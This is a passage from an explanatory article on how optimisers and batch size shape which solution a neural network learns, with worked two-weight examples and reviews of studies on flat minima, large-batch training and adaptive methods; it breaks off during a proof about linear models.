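# How the choice of optimiser shapes which solution a neural network learns

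## What the optimiser decides when many solutions fit the data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, an algorithm called the optimiser changes these parameters step by step until the network's outputs on a set of examples come close to the known answers. The training loss measures how far off the outputs are. Squared loss, for example, is the sum of the squared errors, and it reaches zero only when the network gets every training example exactly right. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter, and the optimiser's update rule is the formula that turns gradients into changes to the parameters.

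A network is trained to generalise well, which means having a low test error (the error on fresh examples). Low training loss does not guarantee this. A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the examples perfectly with many different parameter settings. These settings, called interpolating solutions, can give different answers on new inputs. Since they all fit the training data equally well, something else in the training procedure must determine which one the network learns, and the update rule is one candidate.

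Implicit regularisation usually means a preference among equally good fits that comes from the training procedure. Explicit regularisation is a penalty or constraint written into the training objective, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines implicit regularisation as the selection of one interpolating solution by an optimisation path. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) instead keeps "regularisation" for methods that sacrifice some fit, and uses "implicit inductive bias" for a preference among perfect fits. That distinction is fair, but most of the literature treats "implicit regularisation" and "implicit bias" as synonyms.

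### Why there are infinitely many perfect fits

Each training example gives one equation that the parameters must satisfy, which sets the network's output on that input equal to the target answer. Each equation usually removes one dimension from the set of solutions, so a network with n parameters and d training examples has a surface of perfect fits with n − d dimensions. Cooper (2018) proved this in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* for squared loss and networks with smooth activation functions (the non-linear functions that the network's units apply). A network with a million parameters and 50,000 examples would have a 950,000-dimensional surface of perfect fits.

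The theorem holds "generically", meaning that the count can fail for some data sets, but an arbitrarily small change to the data can restore it. The theorem also doesn't establish that the surface contains any points. Cooper therefore showed separately that, with suitable activation functions, a feedforward network can fit any d distinct inputs if its last hidden layer has at least d units.

Some solutions that fit the training data have different parameters but compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the list of parameters but not the function. Other solutions can give different outputs on inputs outside the training set.

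### The update rules

In the table, w stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the step size, or learning rate. Muon updates a whole matrix of weights at a time, so W and G are matrices.

| Optimiser | Update | What it does to the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | w ← w − ηg | Follows the gradient of the whole training set as it stands. |
| SGD (stochastic gradient descent) | w ← w − ηg, with g from a random batch | Replaces the full gradient with a cheap, noisy estimate. |
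| Momentum | m ← μm + g, then w ← w − ηm | Adds a fading sum of earlier gradients to the current one. |
| Sign descent | w ← w − η sign(g) | Keeps the sign of each coordinate and throws away its size. |
| Adam | m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g; v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²; w ← w − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε) | Averages the gradient over time and divides each coordinate by its recent typical size. |
| Idealised Muon | G = UΣVᵀ, then W ← W − ηUVᵀ | Keeps the directions in the gradient matrix and gives them all equal strength. |

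Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) keeps one running average of the gradient (m) and another of its square (v); the hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. The default settings are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε is the stabilising constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio m̂/√v̂ rarely goes much above one in size, so a single step moves each parameter by roughly η at most, however steep the loss. Multiplying the loss by a thousand makes gradient descent's steps a thousand times longer but hardly changes Adam's. AdaGrad and RMSProp, two older methods, also rescale each coordinate by its past gradients, and all three are called adaptive methods. AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the rescaling, was long the standard for language models.

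Muon is based on the singular value decomposition G = UΣVᵀ, which splits a matrix into separate channels, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called the singular value. For example, the gradient matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. Gradient descent uses this matrix unchanged, so it moves three times as far in the strong channel as in the weak one. Sign descent turns every entry into 1, which changes the singular values to 2 and 0, so it doesn't move in the weak channel. Idealised Muon, which *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) writes without momentum, sets both singular values to 1, giving the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).

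The working version of Muon only approximates this. It applies momentum, then a short series of polynomials, called the Newton–Schulz iteration, that push the singular values towards one. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, calculate that after five steps of the original polynomial, a singular value that starts below about 0.003 (as a fraction of the matrix's overall size) still ends at 0.1 or less. They trained models of 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that singular values shrink as models grow, very fast in some late layers. A fixed set of polynomials will therefore leave more singular values well below one in the largest models.

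In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) intend the method only for the hidden layers' weight matrices, and leave the embeddings, the output layer and all scalar and vector parameters to AdamW. A network "trained with Muon" is therefore trained with two optimisers. Magakyan and colleagues list Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the very large networks trained this way.

### Norms and steepest descent

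Most of these rules follow one recipe with different measures of length, called norms. For a vector, the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value, so the vector (3, −4) has norms 7, 5 and 4. For a matrix, the Frobenius norm is the Euclidean length of its entries treated as one vector. The spectral norm is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has a Frobenius norm of about 3.16 and a spectral norm of 3.

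Steepest descent in a norm means stepping in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of length, with length measured by that norm. Formally, it picks the step Δw that minimises

g·Δw + (λ/2)‖Δw‖²

where the first term is the predicted change in the loss, the second is a charge for the length of the step, and λ is a constant chosen in advance. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, match the norms to the rules. With the l2 norm (or the Frobenius norm, for a matrix) the answer is gradient descent. With the l-infinity norm only the largest movement costs anything, so every coordinate may as well move equally far, and the answer is sign descent. The spectral norm has the same effect on singular values, which gives the UVᵀ of idealised Muon.

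The l1 norm measures a step by the total change across all coordinates. For a given total, the loss falls most when the whole change is made to the coordinate with the largest slope. This method is coordinate descent, which *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) treats as steepest descent under the l1 norm.

Adam belongs to this family only in a simplified form. Without the two running averages and ε, m̂/√v̂ becomes g/|g|, which is the sign of g. Bernstein and Newhouse regard the precise role of the averages as perhaps still an open problem, so results for sign descent are only suggestive for Adam itself.

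### Two weights and one example

Take a model with two weights and no hidden layer, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The training set has one example, x = (2, 1) with the answer y = 1, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(2w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Every pair of weights on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits perfectly. Training starts with both weights at zero.

The gradient is r·(2, 1), where r = 2w₁ + w₂ − 1 is the current error. Only r changes during training, so the gradient always lies along (2, 1), which makes the end points easy to find.

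- Gradient descent moves along (2, 1). At (2t, t) the output is 5t, which equals 1 when t = 0.2, so it ends at (0.4, 0.2).
- Sign descent turns (2, 1) into (1, 1). At (t, t) the output is 3t, so it ends at (1/3, 1/3). The steps have to shrink for this to work: with a fixed step of 0.1, both weights would hop between 0.3 and 0.4 for ever.
- Coordinate descent always finds the first slope twice as large as the second, so it moves w₁ alone and ends at (0.5, 0).

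| Optimiser | Solution | l1 norm | l2 norm | l-infinity norm | Output on (1, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 | **0.447** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Sign descent | (1/3, 1/3) | 0.667 | 0.471 | **0.333** | −0.17 |
| Coordinate descent | (0.5, 0) | **0.5** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each number in bold is the smallest value of its norm among all perfect fits, not just these three. Every perfect fit satisfies 2w₁ + w₂ = 1. The left side is at most twice the l1 norm of w, so the l1 norm is at least 1/2. The left side is also at most three times the l-infinity norm, so the l-infinity norm is at least 1/3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side is at most √5 times the l2 norm, so the l2 norm is at least 1/√5, or about 0.447. Each optimiser's solution reaches the bound for that optimiser's norm.

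If the sign of the output is the predicted class, the three models disagree about the new input (1, −1.5). The models trained with gradient descent and coordinate descent put it in the positive class, and the model trained with sign descent puts it in the negative class. The training example doesn't show any of them to be wrong, because the output on the new input is 4w₁ − 1.5 along the line of perfect fits, which can be any number.

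Adam reaches the same solution as sign descent here. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that, when ε is negligible, adaptive methods reach the sign solution under a condition that this example meets. Idealised Muon with shrinking steps reaches the same solution as gradient descent, because a matrix with one row has only one singular value and so there is nothing to equalise.

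The starting point and the way the model represents its inputs also help determine which solution gradient descent reaches. If it starts from (1, 1) instead of zero, it ends at (0.2, 0.6), with an output of −0.7 on the new input. If it starts from zero but the first feature is measured in units twice as large, the training example becomes (1, 1) and the new input becomes (0.5, −1.5). Gradient descent then ends at (0.5, 0.5), and the output is −0.5. Each change flips the predicted class, even though the optimiser is the same. In a real network, the starting point and the representation are much harder to hold fixed.

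The example is also simpler than the general case. Gunasekar and colleagues show that if gradient descent on a linear model with squared loss reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one closest to the starting point in l2 distance, whatever the step size or batch size. Adding momentum doesn't change this if the weights start at zero. Steepest descent in other norms has no such guarantee. When they used it in the l4/3 norm to fit three weights to two data points, the end point depended on the step size. Even as the step size went to zero, the method missed the solution with the smallest l4/3 norm. Coordinate descent can also miss the solution with the smallest l1 norm.

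The margin is the smallest value of y(w·x) over the training set, divided by the norm of w. It measures how far the worst-placed training example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. In the same example, y(w·x) is 1 for every perfect fit, so the perfect fit with the smallest norm also has the largest margin in that norm. Classifiers usually train on other losses, such as the logistic loss, which never reach zero. If a linear classifier trained on such a loss can separate the data, its weights grow without limit and only their direction can converge. Several theorems connect that direction to the margin, including results from 2005 and 2013 on coordinate descent and the extension by Gunasekar and colleagues to steepest descent in any norm.

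The sharpness of a solution is the largest curvature of the training loss there, given by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. (Bernstein and Newhouse also use the word for their constant λ, which is unrelated to this definition.) In the example, the Hessian has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1) and eigenvalues 5 and 0, so the loss is steep across the line of perfect fits and flat along it. Cooper's general result follows the same pattern, with d positive eigenvalues and n − d zeros at a perfect fit. Sharpness is the same at every solution of a linear model but can differ between perfect fits of a neural network, so it might help explain why some of them generalise better.

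### Where the idea came from

The modern discussion goes back to *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014). An inductive bias is whatever inclines a learning method towards some solutions over others. The textbook candidate for neural networks was size. Larger networks can represent more complicated functions, so beyond some point extra units should increase the test error. Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects), using SGD with momentum and no explicit regularisation. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training set without error, yet the test error kept falling as they added more.

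They then tried to provoke overfitting. They relabelled smaller data sets so that a small network could represent the labels exactly, then changed five per cent of those labels at random. Larger networks had enough capacity to memorise the noise, but test error still fell as network size increased. The researchers suggested that the optimisation might be introducing implicit regularisation, perhaps towards solutions of small norm. They drew an analogy with matrix factorisation, where limiting the norm of the factors often works better than limiting their number.

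Neyshabur and colleagues give strong evidence that limited size is not what keeps these networks from overfitting, but much weaker evidence about the role of optimisers. They also tried full-batch conjugate gradient descent, a quite different algorithm without sampling noise, and saw almost identical behaviour. This is expected in the linear case because, as Wilson and colleagues point out, SGD, momentum and conjugate gradient all reach the same solution with the smallest l2 norm when started at zero. The 2014 experiments thus made a good case that something in training favours solutions that generalise well, but left open whether changing the update rule would change which solution the network learns.

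### A faster optimiser or a different solution

How fast an optimiser lowers the loss and which solution it reaches are separate questions, though people often confuse them. In the two-weight example, gradient descent with η = 0.02 removes a tenth of the remaining error at each step and needs 44 steps to bring it below one per cent. With η = 0.2 it reaches zero error in one step. Both runs end at the same solution, (0.4, 0.2). Sign descent ends at a different one, however many steps it takes.

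The headline numbers for new optimisers mostly measure speed. Jordan and colleagues report that Muon is more than 30 per cent more sample-efficient and adds less than 3 per cent to running time, and Magakyan and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2025) as finding it twice as compute-efficient as AdamW. These gains may be excellent reasons to use Muon, but they are not evidence that it finds a different kind of solution.

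Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, make the second claim and attribute the field's neglect of it to habits borrowed from convex optimisation, the study of bowl-shaped losses in which every local minimum is also a global one. They argue that the choice of optimiser affects only speed when the loss is convex, but affects which solution is reached when it is not. This is not quite right, because the two-weight loss is convex and different optimisers still reach different solutions on it. The choice affects only speed when the loss has a unique minimum, which a convex loss may or may not have.

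Experiments can confuse how fast an optimiser trains with which solution it reaches. If two networks stop after the same number of steps, the one with the faster optimiser will have the lower training loss, and its test error may differ for that reason alone. To show that two optimisers favour different solutions, an experiment needs to compare them at equal training loss, with the step size and other settings tuned equally carefully for both.

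Magakyan and colleagues trained each of their language models on the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount of text, roughly twenty tokens (word pieces) per parameter. At that ratio, the parameter count gives no reason to expect a perfect fit. We can still ask a weaker version of the question about selection, which is whether two models with the same loss can differ in what they have learned.

The lines of research on these questions overlapped in time and appear here in the order they began, starting with batch size.

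## 2016 to 2022: whether small batches are needed for good generalisation

In the mid-2010s most people who trained neural networks used small batches, typically of 32 to 512 examples, and many believed that this helped the networks generalise. Smaller batches make SGD's gradient estimates noisier. According to the usual explanation, this noise is strong enough to move the weights out of narrow valleys in the training loss but not out of wide ones. SGD would then tend to end in a wide valley, called a flat minimum, where networks would generalise well. Full-batch gradient descent has no sampling noise, so it would stay in whichever valley it entered first.

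This belief combines two claims that need separate evidence: that small batches lead to flatter solutions, and that flatter solutions have lower test error. The second claim is older, and *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) traces it to papers from 1993 and 1997 that relied on the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that takes the fewest bits to write down. At a flat minimum, you can round the weights coarsely without raising the loss much, so they take fewer bits. A more visual argument is that the loss on new data looks like a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, and a small shift raises the loss less in a wide valley than in a narrow one.

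The question also mattered in practice because large batches are easier to split across many processors. If they harm generalisation, that limits how much extra hardware can speed up training.

### The evidence for flat minima

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) gave the best-known experimental support for the belief that small batches are needed for good generalisation. The researchers trained six networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and TIMIT (recorded speech). Small batches had 256 examples, and large ones had 10 per cent of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR). They used Adam for both and trained until the loss stopped improving. Training accuracy averaged above 98 per cent for every network and batch size.

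| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
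| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

Keskar and colleagues measured the sharpness in the table by searching a small box around each solution for the highest training loss, because finding the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian required too much computation. Each weight w could change by up to ε(|w| + 1), with ε = 0.001, and they recorded the rise in the loss as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution. The search was inexact, so they repeated it in random 100-dimensional slices of the weight space. The large-batch solutions were again sharper, by factors of about 12 to 84.

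These figures show only that poor test accuracy and sharpness appear together. Another of their experiments gives more evidence about when the difference arises. They trained networks with small batches for 100 epochs (passes through the training set), saved the weights after each epoch, and continued from every saved point with large batches. Runs that switched after only a few epochs had the usual poor accuracy and high sharpness, while those that switched later had better accuracy and lower sharpness. Large batches can therefore reach a good solution if small batches have already brought the weights close to one.

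Results in an appendix to the same paper fit the flat-minima explanation less well. When Keskar and colleagues added randomly reflected, rotated and shifted copies of the training images, the large-batch networks generalised nearly as well as the small-batch ones. The deep networks even scored slightly higher with large batches than with small ones (90.26 against 89.82 per cent on CIFAR-10, and 65.88 against 63.05 per cent on CIFAR-100). The sharpness of the large-batch deep network on CIFAR-10 was still 469, more than fifty times the small-batch figure in the table. If sharpness made large-batch networks generalise badly, this network should have done badly too.

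### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(z, 0) for an input z. If you multiply all the weights going into such a unit by a positive number α and divide the weights coming out of it by α, the network computes the same function. This rescaling can therefore change the network's sharpness without changing its test error.

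Two settings of a network's weights can compute the same function but differ greatly in sharpness, measured as the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian. For example, a network with one hidden unit and two weights outputs w₂·max(w₁x, 0) and is trained on a single example, x = 1 with target y = 1. For positive weights, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit the example perfectly, and both compute max(x, 0) for every input. At a perfect fit, the Hessian has rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²), so its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂². The sharpness is therefore 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

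Keskar and colleagues' measure partly corrects for this, because its box lets larger weights move further. In the example, the measure rises about ninefold between the two settings, while the Hessian's largest eigenvalue rises fiftyfold. Dinh and colleagues showed that this correction isn't enough. For any solution of such a network that computes a non-constant function, a suitable α gives an equivalent solution with high sharpness on this kind of measure. They also proved that an equivalent solution can have a largest Hessian eigenvalue as large as you like. They could not show that the version of the measure that uses random slices has the same problem.

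The objection rules out raw sharpness as a sufficient explanation of test error, but it doesn't show that training ever reaches the lopsided solutions. In the example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² almost constant, so a run that starts from two small positive weights ends near (1, 1) rather than (10, 0.1). Sharpness could still distinguish the solutions that optimisers find in practice, but we can only find out by experiment.

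Adaptive sharpness removes this problem by scaling the perturbation of each weight by that weight's size. This is equivalent to multiplying the Hessian entry for weights i and j by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. In the example, the scaled Hessian has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) at both settings, with a largest eigenvalue of 2, so the two equivalent networks are equally sharp by this measure.

### How well sharpness predicts test error

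The largest early test supported sharpness as a predictor of generalisation. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tried three values for each of seven training settings, including batch size, learning rate, depth and optimiser. This gave 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10, and repeats and a second data set brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They aimed to stop every network at the same training loss, then checked how well each of about 40 measures ranked the networks by generalisation gap (the difference between test error and training error). They scored this by rank correlation, where 1 means the two orders agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

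Measures based on sharpness did best overall. Among pairs of networks that differed only in batch size, a worst-case sharpness measure had a rank correlation of 0.542 with the generalisation gap, so it ranked about 77 per cent of pairs correctly. Among pairs that differed only in the optimiser, the correlation was 0.297.

However, batch size alone predicted the gap better than this measure did. Ranking the networks by batch size, in the order researchers already believed to be best, gave a correlation of 0.652. This is fairly strong evidence that batch size matters at nearly equal training loss. Its main weakness is that each comparison held the learning rate fixed, so the large batches were never used with the higher learning rate they may have needed.

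Sharpness was a much poorer guide to generalisation in newer networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) used adaptive sharpness, which avoids the rescaling objection. They studied networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes), and large pretrained models that they or others had adapted to new tasks. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Sharpness mostly correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, and these settings improved generalisation in some cases and worsened it in others. In several cases the sharper networks did better on images that differed systematically from the training data. The paper also notes that other researchers had criticised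 Jiang and colleagues' protocol, arguing that it can hide cases where a measure fails.

Sharpness may predict generalisation better when combined with another measure. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) argued that sharpness can't ensure generalisation by itself but might do so together with the norm of the weights. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen pairs of measures, one of sharpness and one of complexity. They counted how often a network that was lower than another on both measures failed to have the smaller generalisation gap. Well-chosen pairs did well across most architectures, optimisers and data sets. But sharpness often had to be measured with fairly large perturbations, because the curvature exactly at the solution could fail as a predictor. Even the best pairs left some settings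 unexplained.

So the link between flatness and low test error depends a lot on how flatness is measured and on the setting. This weakens the usual explanation of why small batches help. Researchers can still study whether small batches help by comparing test accuracy, without measuring sharpness.

### Training longer with large batches

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) suspected in *Train longer, generalize better* that large-batch networks generalised worse because they were trained with too few updates. Researchers usually trained for the same number of epochs at every batch size. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch contains about 390 updates with batches of 128 but only about 12 with batches of 4,096.

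Keskar and colleagues seem to have avoided this problem by training until the loss stopped improving. Hoffer and colleagues found that this rule can stop training too early. If they kept the learning rate at its high initial value, further training improved the final accuracy even while the validation error (the error on held-out examples) showed no visible change, but the benefit appeared only after they lowered the learning rate. They also found that, for every batch size, the distance between the weights and their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of updates. If good solutions lie far from the start, as they supposed, reaching them takes a very large number of updates.

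They then modified large-batch training in three stages. ResNet-44, a 44-layer convolutional network, reached 92.83 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and 86.10 per cent with batches of 4,096.

- Multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the batch sizes, or about 5.7, raised the large-batch figure to 89.30 per cent.
- Changing batch normalisation raised it to 90.50 per cent. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activity using its mean and spread over the current batch. The modified version, "ghost" batch normalisation, calculates these over groups of 128 images even when the batch is larger.
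- Training for 32 times as many epochs, so that both batch sizes had the same number of updates, raised it to 93.07 per cent.

Hoffer and colleagues did this for six networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The large batches ended slightly ahead in five cases and 0.13 points behind in the other. The researchers concluded that large batches have no inherent generalisation problem.

This is good evidence that small batches aren't necessary, but we can learn little from it about the role of noise. The square-root rule comes from calculating the random variance of each step, which is proportional to the square of the learning rate, divided by the batch size. If the batch grows by some factor, multiplying the learning rate by the square root of that factor keeps the variance the same. Hoffer and colleagues therefore chose the learning rate to preserve the noise that the larger batches would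 have removed. Their networks also needed 32 times as many passes through the data, so the method doesn't save any computation.

Other researchers soon showed that large batches could also save time. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes a study that trained networks on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy. After a warm-up period at lower rates, the researchers scaled the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Hoffer and colleagues had found this linear rule less effective on CIFAR-10, which suggests that no single rule works everywhere.

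### Full-batch training, step by step

A batch of 8,192 is still a small sample of ImageNet. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for every update in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*. They cite a 2020 study in which full-batch gradient descent did not match SGD, even with tuning and long training.

They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer relative of the network above. The SGD baseline ran for 300 epochs with batches of 128, momentum, weight decay, and random flips and crops of the images. The table shows accuracy on held-out images as they modified training, starting from plain full-batch descent. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

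| Training run | Updates | Accuracy | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% | 0.0017 |
| Full batch, baseline settings | 300 | 75.42% | 0.521 |
| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% | 0.035 |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% | 0.0017 |
| Gradient penalty on blocks of 128, doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% | 0.0016 |
| Gradient penalty on blocks of 32 instead | 3,000 | 95.68% | 0.0016 |

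The plain full-batch run is not a fair test of generalisation because it had not fitted the training data. It made only 300 updates, one per epoch, and its training loss was about 300 times that of SGD.

To fix this, Geiping and colleagues trained for 3,000 epochs. They raised the learning rate slowly to 0.4 over the first 400 updates and then lowered it to about 0.1. Training was still unstable, with sudden jumps in the loss, so they added gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a limit (here 0.25) without changing its direction. This limits how far the weights can move in one update.

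The clipped run is the most informative in the table because its training loss matched SGD's. By this point, better optimisation had closed 18.4 points of the original 20.3-point gap. The two methods' solutions fitted the training data equally well, so the remaining 1.85 points reflect a difference in generalisation. Batch size was still not the only difference between the runs, since SGD made 39 times as many updates.

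The last modification was a penalty on the squared size of the gradient, calculated separately for each small block of images. Theoretical work from 2020 had identified this penalty as an implicit bias of SGD. Geiping and colleagues kept the blocks fixed throughout training, so the penalty introduced no randomness. At the original learning rate, the penalty raised accuracy to 94.70 per cent with blocks of 128 and 94.97 per cent with blocks of 32. Doubling the learning rate to 0.8 then gave the figures in the table. Without the penalty, doubling the learning rate slightly lowered accuracy, to 93.75 per cent, so it helped only in combination with the penalty.

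The same recipe worked on other architectures with little or no adjustment. Full-batch training with the stronger penalty scored 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than SGD on two larger ResNets and a DenseNet, and 0.5 points lower on VGG-16, an older design.

### Removing the remaining randomness

Random flips and crops were the one source of noise left in these runs, so Geiping and colleagues repeated the comparison without augmentation. The full-batch method reached 89.17 per cent, while SGD reached 84.32 per cent with its default settings and 90.07 per cent after they doubled its learning rate to 0.2. Which method generalised better therefore depended on SGD's learning rate. Doubling it raised SGD's accuracy by 5.75 points, about three times the difference between SGD and the clipped full-batch run in the earlier comparison.

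They also made ten randomly altered copies of each image before training and kept the copies fixed. On this larger data set, one full-batch run reached 95.11 per cent and SGD averaged 95.20 per cent. Augmentation therefore seems to help mainly by providing more varied data, and the randomness seems to contribute little.

Another test removed the randomness by giving SGD the same small batches in the same order in every epoch. Accuracy was 95.25 per cent, against 95.70 per cent with shuffling. Geiping and colleagues attributed most of this small loss to batch normalisation. When they replaced it with a method that doesn't depend on the batch, accuracy was 94.44 per cent without shuffling and 94.55 per cent with it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The advantage of small batches thus doesn't depend on drawing them at random, and updating the weights on one small group of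 images after another appears to be enough.

### Does the batch size still matter?

Geiping and colleagues showed that convolutional networks can generalise well on CIFAR-10 without the gradient noise that many researchers had thought essential. Any theory that explains generalisation purely by sampling noise must therefore be wrong or incomplete for these networks.

The result doesn't show that batch size has no effect. Full-batch descent with tuned optimisation was still almost two points behind SGD, and it caught up only after Geiping and colleagues added a version of SGD's implicit bias to the loss as an explicit regulariser. That regulariser still has a kind of batch size, the number of images in each block, and blocks of 32 worked slightly better than blocks of 128.

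As a control, they also added the penalty to SGD to check whether it was a regulariser that would improve any method. Accuracy went from 95.70 to 95.81 per cent, which is within the variation between runs. We'd expect this if SGD already had most of the same bias, but also if SGD were already close to the best accuracy this network can reach, in which case almost no regulariser would have helped. The control therefore supports their explanation without proving it. Adding both the penalty and the clipping to SGD lowered accuracy to 93.23 per cent in a single run, so settings that suit one method can harm the other.

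The other uncertainty is whether the full-batch runs had enough updates. Geiping and colleagues found no gain from doubling the runs with the penalty to 6,000 updates. Hoffer and colleagues' results suggest that the clipped run without the penalty might have improved with much longer training, possibly reducing the 1.85-point difference. A full-batch run with 117,000 updates would be a better test, but it would take hundreds of times as much computation as the SGD run because each update processes the whole data set.

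### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments support the first half of the old belief, that small batches lead to flatter solutions. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), a convolutional network trained with squared loss settled at a sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) of about 131 with batches of 50, against 202 with full-batch gradient descent. For a fully connected network the difference was only about 17. These results don't depend on Keskar and colleagues' box measure, but they don't show that the flatter network generalises better.

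*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports the familiar pattern of higher test accuracy with smaller batches. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs, without explicit regularisation, reached 100 per cent training accuracy with batches of both 32 and 2,048, but test accuracy was 85.52 per cent with the small batches and 83.27 per cent with the large ones. Because the number of epochs was fixed, the network received about 125,000 updates with the small batches and about 2,000 with the large ones, a flaw that Hoffer and colleagues identified in such comparisons in 2017. The learning rate for the largest batches was also lower than the linear scaling rule would give (0.10 instead of 0.16). Full-batch descent reached only 36.7 per cent training accuracy, so its result doesn't show which solution it would reach if it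 fitted the training data perfectly.

Batch size matters more in theory, at least in simple models. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) analyses two-layer convolutional networks, in which Adam and AdamW with large batches fit the noise in the training data even with weight decay, but generalise well with small batches and weight decay. The paper notes that some modern vision networks do well with large batches, contrary to this prediction, and suggests that architecture and normalisation may be the reason.

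For language models, the batch size also affects which optimiser does better, as *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) and *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) both found.

As of December 2026, the evidence shows that standard image classifiers do not need small batches to generalise well. Small batches still take less computation, since Geiping and colleagues needed ten times as many passes through the data and an extra penalty to generalise as well without them. There is reasonably good evidence that batch size separately affects which solution a network reaches, but the effect on CIFAR-10 looks like a couple of percentage points, much less than the 20 points in the untuned comparison. Nobody has yet measured this effect on CIFAR-10 while both tuning the learning rate for each batch size and keeping the number of updates and the training loss equal.

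## 2017 to 2019: adaptive methods against SGD, and the retest with wider tuning

The experiments on batch size varied the noise in the optimiser's steps and mostly kept the update rule the same. In 2017, Wilson and colleagues began another line of research by comparing SGD with adaptive methods such as Adam, which had become the default in many deep learning frameworks because it trains quickly. They argued that adaptive methods find solutions that generalise worse than SGD's, and supported this with a proof about linear models, a constructed data set on which adaptive methods fail, and experiments with neural networks.

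The proof and the data set are sound, apart from slips in the algebra that don't affect the conclusion. The experiments are more doubtful. Choi, Shallue and colleagues reproduced the best-known result in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019), but it disappeared when they tuned more of the optimisers' settings.

### Why gradient methods reach the fit with the smallest l2 norm

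The proof concerns a linear model with squared loss, like the two-weight example but with any number of training examples and features. Let X be the matrix with one training example per row, and y the list of answers, each +1 or −1. The loss is ½‖Xw − y‖², and the predicted class of a new input x is the sign of w·x. If there are more features than training examples and the rows of X are linearly independent, infinitely many weight vectors w satisfy Xw = y.

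The gradient is Xᵀ(Xw − y). Multiplying any vector by Xᵀ gives a weighted sum of the rows of X, so every gradient is a weighted sum of training examples. The same is true of the gradient on a random batch, which leaves some rows out. If a method starts at w = 0 and only adds up multiples of gradients and its own earlier positions, its weights always have the form w = Xᵀα for some vector α, so they stay in the span of the training examples.

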